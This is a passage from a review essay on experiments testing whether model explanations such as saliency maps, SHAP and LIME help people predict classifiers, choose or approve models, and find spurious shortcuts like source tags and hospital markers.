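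Even the higher figure is low. The network classified 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, sometimes wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known this, but it suggests that the maps conveyed little about how the network behaved. People did worst when the network was wrong, which is when understanding matters most, and predicted its behaviour less than half the time in those cases.

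The maps did change what people noticed. Of the features that participants who saw maps named as important to the network, 84% were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for participants without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that this had a drawback, since maps can't highlight properties of the whole picture, such as contrast and lighting, which can also affect a network. Maps are also nearly useless for explaining why a network missed something, because there is little evidence to highlight.

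*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a much larger experiment, found that the benefit depends on the task. About 1,150 people studied explained examples and then predicted how image classifiers would label new pictures. Saliency maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and some helped with a classifier that sorted leaves in ways most people don't know. The maps did not help people predict errors on ordinary photographs. The methods that scored best on automated tests of faithfulness were not reliably the ones that helped people, so a developer can't assume that the top-scoring method will be the most useful to reviewers.

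These experiments used models that were small by present standards. *ALMANACS* (2023) tests whether explanations help predict a language model's answers, with another language model in place of the human participants. The predictor sees explained answers to yes-or-no questions and has to predict answers to questions from a different distribution, so it can't succeed by finding a close match. On average across topics, none of the four types of explanation tested led to better predictions than no explanation. The models explained were small ones from 2023, and people might find the same explanations more or less useful than a language model does.

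### How people read feature scores

In 2026, researchers looked more closely at what people do with feature scores. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, first listened to 20 students thinking aloud as they predicted a model, then tested 335 people online. Each person worked with one of three datasets and saw no scores, unsigned scores that showed only how much a feature mattered, or signed scores that also showed which of two answers it favoured. This is how often they predicted the model correctly:

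| | No scores | Unsigned scores | Signed scores | Practised with signed scores, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Forest type | 58% | 62% | 95% | 57% |
| Wine quality | 61% | 65% | 84% | 67% |

Students predicted well with signed scores by comparing the bars pointing each way and choosing the side with more. Because the scores belonged to the case they were predicting, this nearly gave them the answer, a problem Hase and Bansal had taken care to prevent. The highest figure comes from the forest data, where the scores came from SHAP and add up to the model's output by design. The other two datasets used LIME, which only approximates that output.

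The last column is a better test of whether people had learned anything about the model. On the forest data, the benefit disappeared. Rawshan and colleagues report lasting learning as a general trend, but none of the three differences between the first and last columns was statistically reliable. Without scores on display, only people who had practised on wine with unsigned scores showed a reliable gain.

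People misused the unsigned scores in several ways. One student classified a wine as the first type whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, regardless of how much of either the wine contained. In the larger study, between 22% and 35% of sessions with these scores best fitted a strategy that ignored them. Another 165 people, about a third of those who tried to take part, were excluded because they failed a short check of whether they could read the display. Data scientists also misread such charts.

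Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a simulation of a human reader. It predicts a new case by recalling similar earlier ones, giving more weight to recent ones. It matched people's answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did, although for signed scores, two of those models did better on a measure that penalises complexity. Designers could use such simulated readers to discard confusing displays early. Rawshan and colleagues stress that conclusions about an explanation still require tests with real people.

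### Whether better understanding leads to better decisions

In the apartment experiments, people understood the two-feature model better but made no better use of it. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on counterfactual explanations that found the opposite pattern. The 236 online participants estimated Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. One group saw only the model's predictions, and a second also saw SHAP scores. A third saw a single counterfactual, for example that the predicted price would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 95 square metres. The fourth saw a counterfactual with a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

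When the prediction and the explanation were both on the screen, people who saw ranges made more accurate estimates than people who saw no explanation. The other two groups did not reliably improve. When participants then had to predict the AI's figure for new houses, no type of explanation helped.

Compared with no explanation, the improvement from ranges was statistically significant, the one from single counterfactuals fell just short of significance, and the one from SHAP scores fell further short. Röber and colleagues present this as clear evidence that ranges are superior, but it is weak evidence because the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another.

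In the last part of the experiment, participants chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the AI. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanation, except when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Then every group mostly chose the AI. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was usually wise. They may also have made better estimates earlier in the experiment simply because they stayed closer to the AI's figures.

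Everyone in the experiment worked with the same moderately accurate model, so nobody knows whether seeing ranges would have made people quicker or slower to abandon a poor one.

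## Choosing between models and approving one for release

The most direct tests of the claim that explanations improve deployment decisions are a handful of experiments in which people chose between models or judged whether a model was good enough to release. Choosing is easier, because a person only has to tell which model is better, even if both are poor. Someone approving a model has to decide whether it is good enough, often with nothing to compare it with.

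### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how people choose between models, using the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of the features that would not help classify other text. They collected 819 web pages about each subject to measure how well each classifier worked on new material.

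| | Held-out newsgroup messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who trusted the held-out test would pick the original classifier, which did little better than a coin toss on the new pages.

The participants were online workers who knew the basics of both subjects but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with at most six words in each explanation, and then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Some saw explanations from LIME, and others from a simpler "greedy" method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The six documents were either chosen at random or selected to cover the most important words with little repetition. This made four groups of 100 people.

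People in all four groups were good at identifying the cleaned classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with the chosen documents than with random ones. Reviewers have time for only a few explanations, so the selection can determine whether they see a model's fault.

No group saw the documents and predictions without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues compare their participants with a developer who follows the test score, but people could also have judged the classifiers by their predictions. They would probably have learned little from the predictions alone. At the held-out error rates, the original classifier would average about 0.4 mistakes on six messages and the cleaned one about 0.7, so the predictions would slightly favour the wrong classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite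 an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems. I would therefore expect a group without explanations to have done not much better than guessing.

Choosing the better classifier raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points over choosing the one with the higher test score, and by about 6 points over choosing at random. Testing both classifiers on the new web pages identifies the better one more reliably than explanations do, and the researchers used this test to establish which choice was correct. The explanations would help a developer who has no such pages, or who hasn't realised that newsgroup messages are unusual. Even the better classifier misclassified about three in ten pages, so a careful reviewer might have rejected both.

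Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation with pairs of models that had almost identical validation scores but differed by at least 5 points on the final test. The simulated reviewer distrusted any of ten planted features that appeared in the explanations, and it chose the better model most reliably with LIME and well-chosen examples. This shows that the explanations contained useful information, but the simulated reviewer recognised every bad feature on sight, so the result doesn't show that people would find that information.

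### Choosing between image classifiers

Im and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning, excluded one, and divided the rest into seven groups of about six. Participants compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one properly and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as buses and trains, so the second was closer to a car detector.

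All participants studied 32 example pictures with both models' predictions and confidence levels, then answered 15 questions. In three, they chose which model to deploy at a station, depending on whether the company cared more about false alarms or missed vehicles. In the other twelve, they judged which model was more likely to be right about a particular picture. The overall score therefore depends mostly on judgements about single pictures, although Im and colleagues call the task model selection.

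Six of the groups saw saliency maps, either with the examples only or with the questions too. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are standard techniques for making such maps. The researchers also made artificial "oracle" maps, which followed simple rules designed to give away the answer. People without maps were right 67.8% of the time, and the other groups scored as follows:

| | Maps with examples only | Maps with examples and questions |
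|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these scores differed significantly from 67.8% after a correction for making six comparisons, which lowered the usual threshold of p = 0.05 to 0.0083. But the experiment was too small to show that the maps were useless. The best group scored 12.2 points higher than the group without maps. The 95% confidence intervals were ±9.1 points for the best group and ±9.7 for the group without maps, so the margin of error for the difference is

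√(9.1² + 9.7²) ≈ 13.3 points

The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of about 25. If the maps raised accuracy by 13 points, an experiment like this would miss the gain about half the time at the usual significance threshold and about three times in four at the corrected one. At the corrected threshold, a group needed to score about 18 points higher to count as significantly better.

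Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect "very small improvements", but a gain of 13 points would not be very small. Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Their widths match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, but each person gave 15 answers, and someone who misunderstood the models would probably get several wrong for the same reason.

The largest difference was in the other direction, with people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout scoring 18.9 points lower than people without maps (p = 0.010, just above the corrected threshold). SmoothGrad produced both the best and the worst scores in the table, perhaps because scores vary so much between groups of six. Having maps during the questions may also have encouraged people to interpret each map instead of remembering the examples. Among those who saw maps only with the examples, 39% mentioned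 comparing new pictures with similar earlier ones, versus 6% of those who had maps throughout.

The oracle maps are informative because they were designed to be more helpful than any real map. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with three of the 24 who saw real maps and one of the six who saw no maps. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but only the oracle maps helped them describe this error. Even so, people with oracle maps did not score reliably higher.

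Participants could also learn a lot without maps, since the 32 examples included cars that fooled one of the models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that source of information in *Conversational Explanations*. They asked 60 people without expertise in AI to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. All three classifiers gave the same answers for the five pictures that participants saw, so only the explanations differed. Anyone who learned nothing from the explanations would be right about a third of the time.

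The researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations. Despite this help, people in the control group who saw LIME explanations were right 36% of the time at first and 32% after studying them alone for 15 minutes. That subgroup had only five people, so these figures are very uncertain. Among the explanation methods, accuracy was highest with Grad-CAM. Participants who could question a chatbot trained to discuss the explanations were the most accurate overall, and the change in accuracy over time differed significantly between the groups. The explanations therefore contained useful information that some people needed help to find.

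The contrast with the newsgroup experiment probably has more to do with the task than with LIME. Spotting an irrelevant word such as "Posting" is easy, but it takes more knowledge to tell which of two sets of highlighted patches on a photograph belongs to the better classifier. A reviewer also can't count on having photographs for which the better model produces the better explanation.

### Trusting a faulty wolf detector

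Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations would make people trust a bad model less. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and chose the photographs so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw a classifier's predictions for ten photographs, without explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

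| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Almost everyone understood the fault after seeing the explanations, and most of those who had trusted the classifier no longer did. However, 17 of the 27 students had already rightly decided not to trust it after seeing only ten predictions, two of which were mistakes that suggested it was relying on snow. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look.

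A more serious limitation is that the students never judged a good model. Their trust in the bad one would also have fallen if LIME's patchwork pictures made people suspicious of every classifier.

*Why Should I Trust You?* has been influential partly because other researchers can reuse its designs. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes the two designs separately. In the first, people look for a known fault in a single model and say whether they would trust it, while a control group sees only the predictions. In the second, people choose between a faulty model and a sound one with similar validation scores. Researchers using the first design can miss a general distrust of models, and the second doesn't let people reject both models. An experiment closer to real approval would have people judge sound and faulty models one at a time.

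### Recommending a model for sale

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) came close to that design. They asked 54 people to imagine working as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's breed predictions, and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

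One model was sound. Others had learned to rely on the background, had learned from wrongly labelled examples, or had lost the trained values in their top layer. In a further test, a model had to classify breeds it had never learned. The median ratings for three of these cases were:

| | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
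| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers clearly rejected both the model with wrong labels and the model with the damaged layer. They mostly cited the predictions as their reason, because they could see that the models had named the wrong breed, and the maps had little influence on their decisions.

The model that relied on the background is the most important case because explanations are supposed to reveal this kind of fault. Most testers said its map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the faulty model got the same median rating as the sound one.

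In a separate test without people, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds against the sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The saliency maps did highlight these backgrounds, so maps can show when a model relies on the background. The testers seem to have noticed something wrong, but many weren't sure enough to reject the model. Perhaps they thought the fault could be in the map rather than the model.

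Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using the maps. That conclusion seems slightly too strong for gradient and SmoothGrad maps, since the median fell by two points when the model relied on the background. The experiment can't show how much the maps contributed, because every tester saw them. The testers also knew the subject well enough to check many of the answers themselves. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might depend less on predictions in a field they know nothing about.

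### When the charts make no sense

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people whose jobs involve building and releasing models. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or a generalized additive model. The models used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had introduced several faults, such as replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at that age.

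Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age, although it was visible in the charts. Many mistook it for a finding about income. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

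Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. Participants answered questions about the charts and rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable the model was and how ready it was for deployment. The researchers had registered the main comparisons before analysing the data.

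People who saw scrambled charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows that they paid some attention to the content. But they did not rate the model as significantly less ready for deployment, and they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the model or the data. Across the survey, 18.3% gave low ratings for readiness, 14.2% were neutral, and about two-thirds leaned towards deployment.

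Their comments help explain the gap. Many relied on experience with similar performance figures, and some said they would ask a customer to trust their judgement. Others made up stories to fit the charts, and people who can explain any pattern this easily will rarely find a reason to reject a model. One participant, who saw the real charts, thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit assets.

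These participants' ratings are partly defensible, but I think a chart that puts irrelevant features at the top should at least delay a release until someone has checked whether the chart is accurate. In the participants' defence, both models were right about 90% of the time on test data, and scrambling the charts did not change that. When the performance figures are good, a strange chart may be a reason to question the charting software. However, the data contained planted faults in every condition, and good test scores did not rule those out. The survey ratings also had no consequences for the participants, and a data scientist who would be blamed for a failed launch might look harder.

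The main comparison had about a hundred people on each side, probably enough to detect a moderate effect on readiness, but it could have missed a small one. People using the generalized additive model read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical charts. These findings suggest that the tool and the person using it can affect how a model is judged, but they don't show that a readable model leads to better approval decisions.

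### Explaining a model's mistakes to the people who would use it

In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) worked with Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer that was considering more complex models to forecast its stores' sales. Analysts and managers were reluctant to adopt a black box, especially after seeing it make a large error. The researchers wanted to know whether explaining such errors would change people's minds.

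Their explanations compared a store's figures with the ranges that would have produced a reasonable forecast. In one example, the store's staff had contracts for 9,628 hours, but the reasonable range was 4,140 to 6,565. The explanation also showed whether forecasts rose or fell as each figure increased.

The 75 participants included data scientists, human resources strategists and senior executives from the company, as well as researchers from the University of Amsterdam. All saw a graph comparing forecasts with actual sales, and learned that 4% of forecasts had large errors. Then 44 of them saw explanations of particular errors and 31 did not.

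People who were given explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors. They also answered 81% of test questions correctly, although the group without explanations could not take the same test. But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they trusted the model, thought its outputs mostly reasonable, or would support using it for forecasting. This held for company staff and university researchers separately.

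Nobody established what the right decision was, so this isn't clearly a failure. The model fitted the sales data well, and everyone already knew how often its forecasts were badly wrong. Learning why a particular forecast failed may not have been a good reason for them to change their minds either way.

The explanations were also less informative than they looked. All five of the most important figures were outside their reasonable ranges in 48% of cases with large errors, but also in 24% of the other cases. Only 4% of forecasts had large errors, so among 1,000 forecasts, all five figures would be out of range in about 19 with large errors and about 230 without. A manager who concluded that unusual figures usually cause large errors would be wrong. Managers also could not have used the explanations as a warning, because the researchers computed them after they knew the actual sales.

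Lucic and colleagues recruited the explanation group first and the comparison group afterwards, rather than assigning people at random. The two groups had similar attitudes at the start, which makes the comparison more credible, but 75 people is not enough to rule out a modest effect. Among those who saw explanations, the university researchers were more willing to support the model than the company's own staff, who would have had to deal with its mistakes. A study of approval that recruits only researchers or students may therefore overestimate how easily a model would get approved.

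### When more information makes a bad model look better

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that no responsible reviewer should approve. It predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that every candidate would pass.

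The participants, who were members of the public, judged whether each of eight candidates would pass the exam. One group of 28 saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a short note about where the model came from. A second group of 27 also saw figures for the model's accuracy. A third group of 28 saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. The information was accurate but did not reveal that the model used only race and gender.

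People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they still followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. They were also more satisfied with the explanation.

The effect on perceived fairness was weaker. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with the least information rated the model 3.9 out of 7 on racial fairness, and the other two rated it about 4.8. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised concerns about race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

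These results are a good reason to worry about long model reports. A developer could fill a report with true statements about data and accuracy, and a reviewer could come away reassured about something the report never addressed. The extra material was also misleading, because showing grades and class rank next to a prediction suggests that the model used them. Developers may do this by accident, but Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies showing that people can also manipulate explanations on purpose to make a model look better than it is.

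But Correll and colleagues did not test an explanation that gave the model's actual reasons. A correct list of influential features would have contained only race and gender, and I expect many participants would have objected. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant information can increase trust in a bad model, but not whether relevant information would reduce it. It also had no fair model for comparison, and it measured trust and agreement on individual candidates instead of asking anyone to approve the model.

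### Why the results differ

The experiments vary so much in design that counting successes and failures would be misleading.

| Study | Comparison without explanations | Models people judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroups | None | Better and worse | People were good at choosing the better one |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves | Same people, beforehand | Faulty only | Trust fell |
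| Im and colleagues | Separate group | Sound and faulty | No reliable difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Guessing, at one in three | Three levels of accuracy | Near guessing with LIME when studied alone |
| Adebayo and colleagues | None | Sound and faulty | People relied mostly on predictions |
| Kaur and colleagues | Scrambled charts instead | Accurate, but with planted data faults | Readiness ratings did not change |
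| Lucic and colleagues | Separate group | One accurate model | Support did not change |
| Correll and colleagues | Group with less information | Discriminatory only | Trust rose |

Only Im and colleagues used both a separate group without explanations and a mix of sound and faulty models. Their groups had about six people each, so the best-designed comparison is also one of the least precise. The two clearly positive results come from the team that invented LIME, which deliberately built the fault into the wolf detector.

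The results probably differ partly because people could learn more from the predictions in some experiments than in others. In the newsgroup experiment, the predictions gave people almost no reason to prefer the better classifier, so the explanations could add a lot. The quality testers could see that a model had named the wrong breed, and the people comparing vehicle detectors could see one of them getting cars wrong. In those cases, even a good explanation might not have changed many decisions.

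People also need to recognise the fault when they see it. Snow and the word "Posting" are obviously bad reasons for a classifier's answer. A jump in income at age 38 is harder to recognise as a fault because people can think of a story to explain it. In the bar exam study, the fault was not on the screen, so more careful reading would not have revealed it.

Comparing a model with a second one may also help. People who saw the two newsgroup classifiers side by side could notice that only one relied on words from message headers. The data scientists and the retailer's staff each judged a single model and could not know how strange a good model's explanations usually look. Reviewers at a bank or hospital are often in the same position, since the developer typically brings them one finished model. They could also ask to see a simpler model's explanations for comparison.

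No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. Researchers could test this by giving professional reviewers pairs of models with equally good test scores, where one model in each pair has a hidden fault. Half the reviewers would see explanations. Some would see the models separately and others side by side, and all could reject both.

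## Finding and repairing a model's faults before release

Developers also use explanations to look for specific faults they can fix, such as reliance on a hospital's label, or to improve the model. A misleading explanation does less harm here than in approving a model, because a developer who draws a wrong conclusion from a chart can test it on the model and lose only some time. Guo and colleagues describe debugging as a decision in which the action is the repaired model and the payoff is its accuracy on new data.

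### A source tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a deep neural network and an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs and had excellent test scores. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, had learned to read the faces of the people questioning him.

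The researchers made heatmaps with a technique that passes the model's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. On a picture of a horse and rider, the neural network's heatmap highlighted them, but the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a line of text giving the picture's source. The researchers went back to the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, though nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive of horses.

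They then checked this by editing some pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, but had almost no effect on the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not suspect the tag beforehand. The classifier scored well on the collection's own test pictures, so testing on them could not reveal the fault. Testing on photographs from another source probably would have, because the classifier would have missed many horses. But accuracy can drop for many reasons, so someone would still have had to find the tag.

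The neural network had a different fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it with software that sorts heatmaps into groups, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so the developers' software pads the edges. The padding on pictures of aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Testing on new photographs might never have revealed the fault, because most aeroplanes would still be against the sky and the same software would pad them the same way.

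### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

Several teams had reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but many had taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore separate the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, strongly suspected from the start that the models were relying on such differences. They built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital.

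Their models did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity did not explain the drop. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The researchers turned to saliency maps only after this. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on published X-rays, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The researchers also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed the letters too.

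To confirm that the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

The external test had shown that something was wrong, and the way the data were put together had suggested a possible cause. The saliency maps identified the specific cues. DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, because a test at a second hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. For example, if more men than women tested positive at both hospitals, a model that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, as theirs could, would gain accuracy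 at both without detecting any disease.

This is a good argument against relying only on external tests, but a weaker one for relying on saliency maps, because a highlighted chest might mean that the model is using the lungs or detecting the patient's sex. For repairs, the researchers recommend collecting and processing X-rays the way the intended hospitals do, and training models to score the visible signs of disease, but they did not test either repair.

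### Removing words from a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues did carry out a repair, on the newsgroup classifier that was right about only 57.3% of new web pages. They recruited online workers who were not experts in machine learning and ran three rounds:

1. Ten people each saw ten messages, with up to ten influential words from each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each person's words from the data and retrained, which gave ten classifiers.
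2. Five new people reviewed each of those classifiers in the same way, which gave 50.
3. Five more people reviewed each of the 50, which gave 250.

Average accuracy on the web pages improved, more so with messages picked by LIME's selection method than with random ones. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working in turn produced a better classifier in about 11 minutes. With the selected messages, the users removed about 200 words in total, and at least half of the users agreed on 174 of them.

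The researchers knew about the fault in advance. The workers did not know about the web pages, but they knew to look for words to delete. Testing the classifier on the web pages immediately exposes the fault but not the words that cause it. A developer who guessed that message headers were the problem could strip them out automatically, but Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often, which few developers would think to list.

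The experiment had no group that removed words without LIME. People might have done as well with a list of the words most strongly associated with each newsgroup, which takes seconds to compute. Text models are also unusually easy to repair this way, because anyone can read the words and a developer can delete them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies the same idea to models that classify images using concepts people can recognise. In six sessions, computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious, so that developers could remove them and retrain the model.

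### Faults nobody thought to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user has no suspicion. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets they added a signal to all the pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then measured how far each model relied on the signal:

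score = P( f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the model's answer for picture x without the signal, and j is the class that had the signal in training. A score of 0.9 means adding the signal changes the answer to j for 90% of the pictures that the model had put in other classes. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal.

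The researchers tested saliency maps, rankings of the most influential training examples, and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. When the researchers knew about the tag and explained pictures that contained it, the maps highlighted it and TCAV detected it. Both techniques did poorly with the blurred background. When the researchers explained only pictures without the tag, none of the techniques clearly revealed the fault.

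The explanations worked best when the user already knew the fault, because the user has to choose the images and concepts that the techniques examine. A saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and TCAV can't score a concept that nobody thought of. But developers who already suspect the tag need explanations least, because they can paste it onto some pictures and see whether the model's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which models were faulty.

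Lapuschkin and colleagues found a tag they weren't looking for, partly because it was common. If a fifth of horse pictures have one, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one in a hundred had a tag, the figure would be about 10%. The tag was also easy to see and obviously irrelevant, like the snow behind the wolves. I expect explanations to reveal unsuspected faults of this kind fairly often, and to miss rare or subtle ones.

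Saliency maps also produced false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that ignored it. On the dog pictures, these maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. A developer who trusted them could waste days removing a harmless tag, though pasting the tag onto a few pictures would show whether the model used it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals and did not warn the others. The median ratings out of 5 were:

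| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no technique was effective without a warning, and that with a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model. That is fair if the aim is rejection. But among people who weren't warned, maps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The researchers report the lower ratings as statistically significant. For debugging, doubt about the faulty model is useful if it leads to a further test. The ratings don't show whether people could identify the fault, which a developer needs to do to fix it.

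*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion. It proposes a way to measure how well explanations can reveal unknown spurious correlations, and argues that some types of explanation may be effective. Even if an explanation contains evidence of such a correlation, a developer still has to notice it.

### What developers do with explanations

About twenty of the fifty people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed were data scientists whose teams did not use explanations. They hoped explanations would help them see why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. The organisations that did use explanations mostly gave them to engineers. Bhatt and colleagues suggest this is because explanations often conflict with what experts believe, which an engineer can investigate but which would only confuse a customer. These conflicts arise partly because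 models pick up spurious correlations.

One company was building models to recognise drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers discovered from heatmaps that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. They could check heatmaps on tiny datasets, but they had 100 million video frames, and averaging heatmaps across videos gave them nothing useful. They considered sorting the heatmaps into groups, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but people would still have had to label every group. An insurer wanted to find the past drivers who had most influenced a customer's risk score, but kept getting the same few unusual drivers whoever the customer was.

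Most of the organisations using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that promotes good practice, so these interviews are weak evidence of how many developers use explanations at all. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) report less encouraging results in *Faulty or Ready?*, for which they asked 18 practitioners to investigate a hypothetical vision model and decide whether to deploy it or fix it first. The practitioners worked in very different ways and overlooked some kinds of fault. Most did not know the research on debugging models, and they generally did not use its tools, even where they might have helped.

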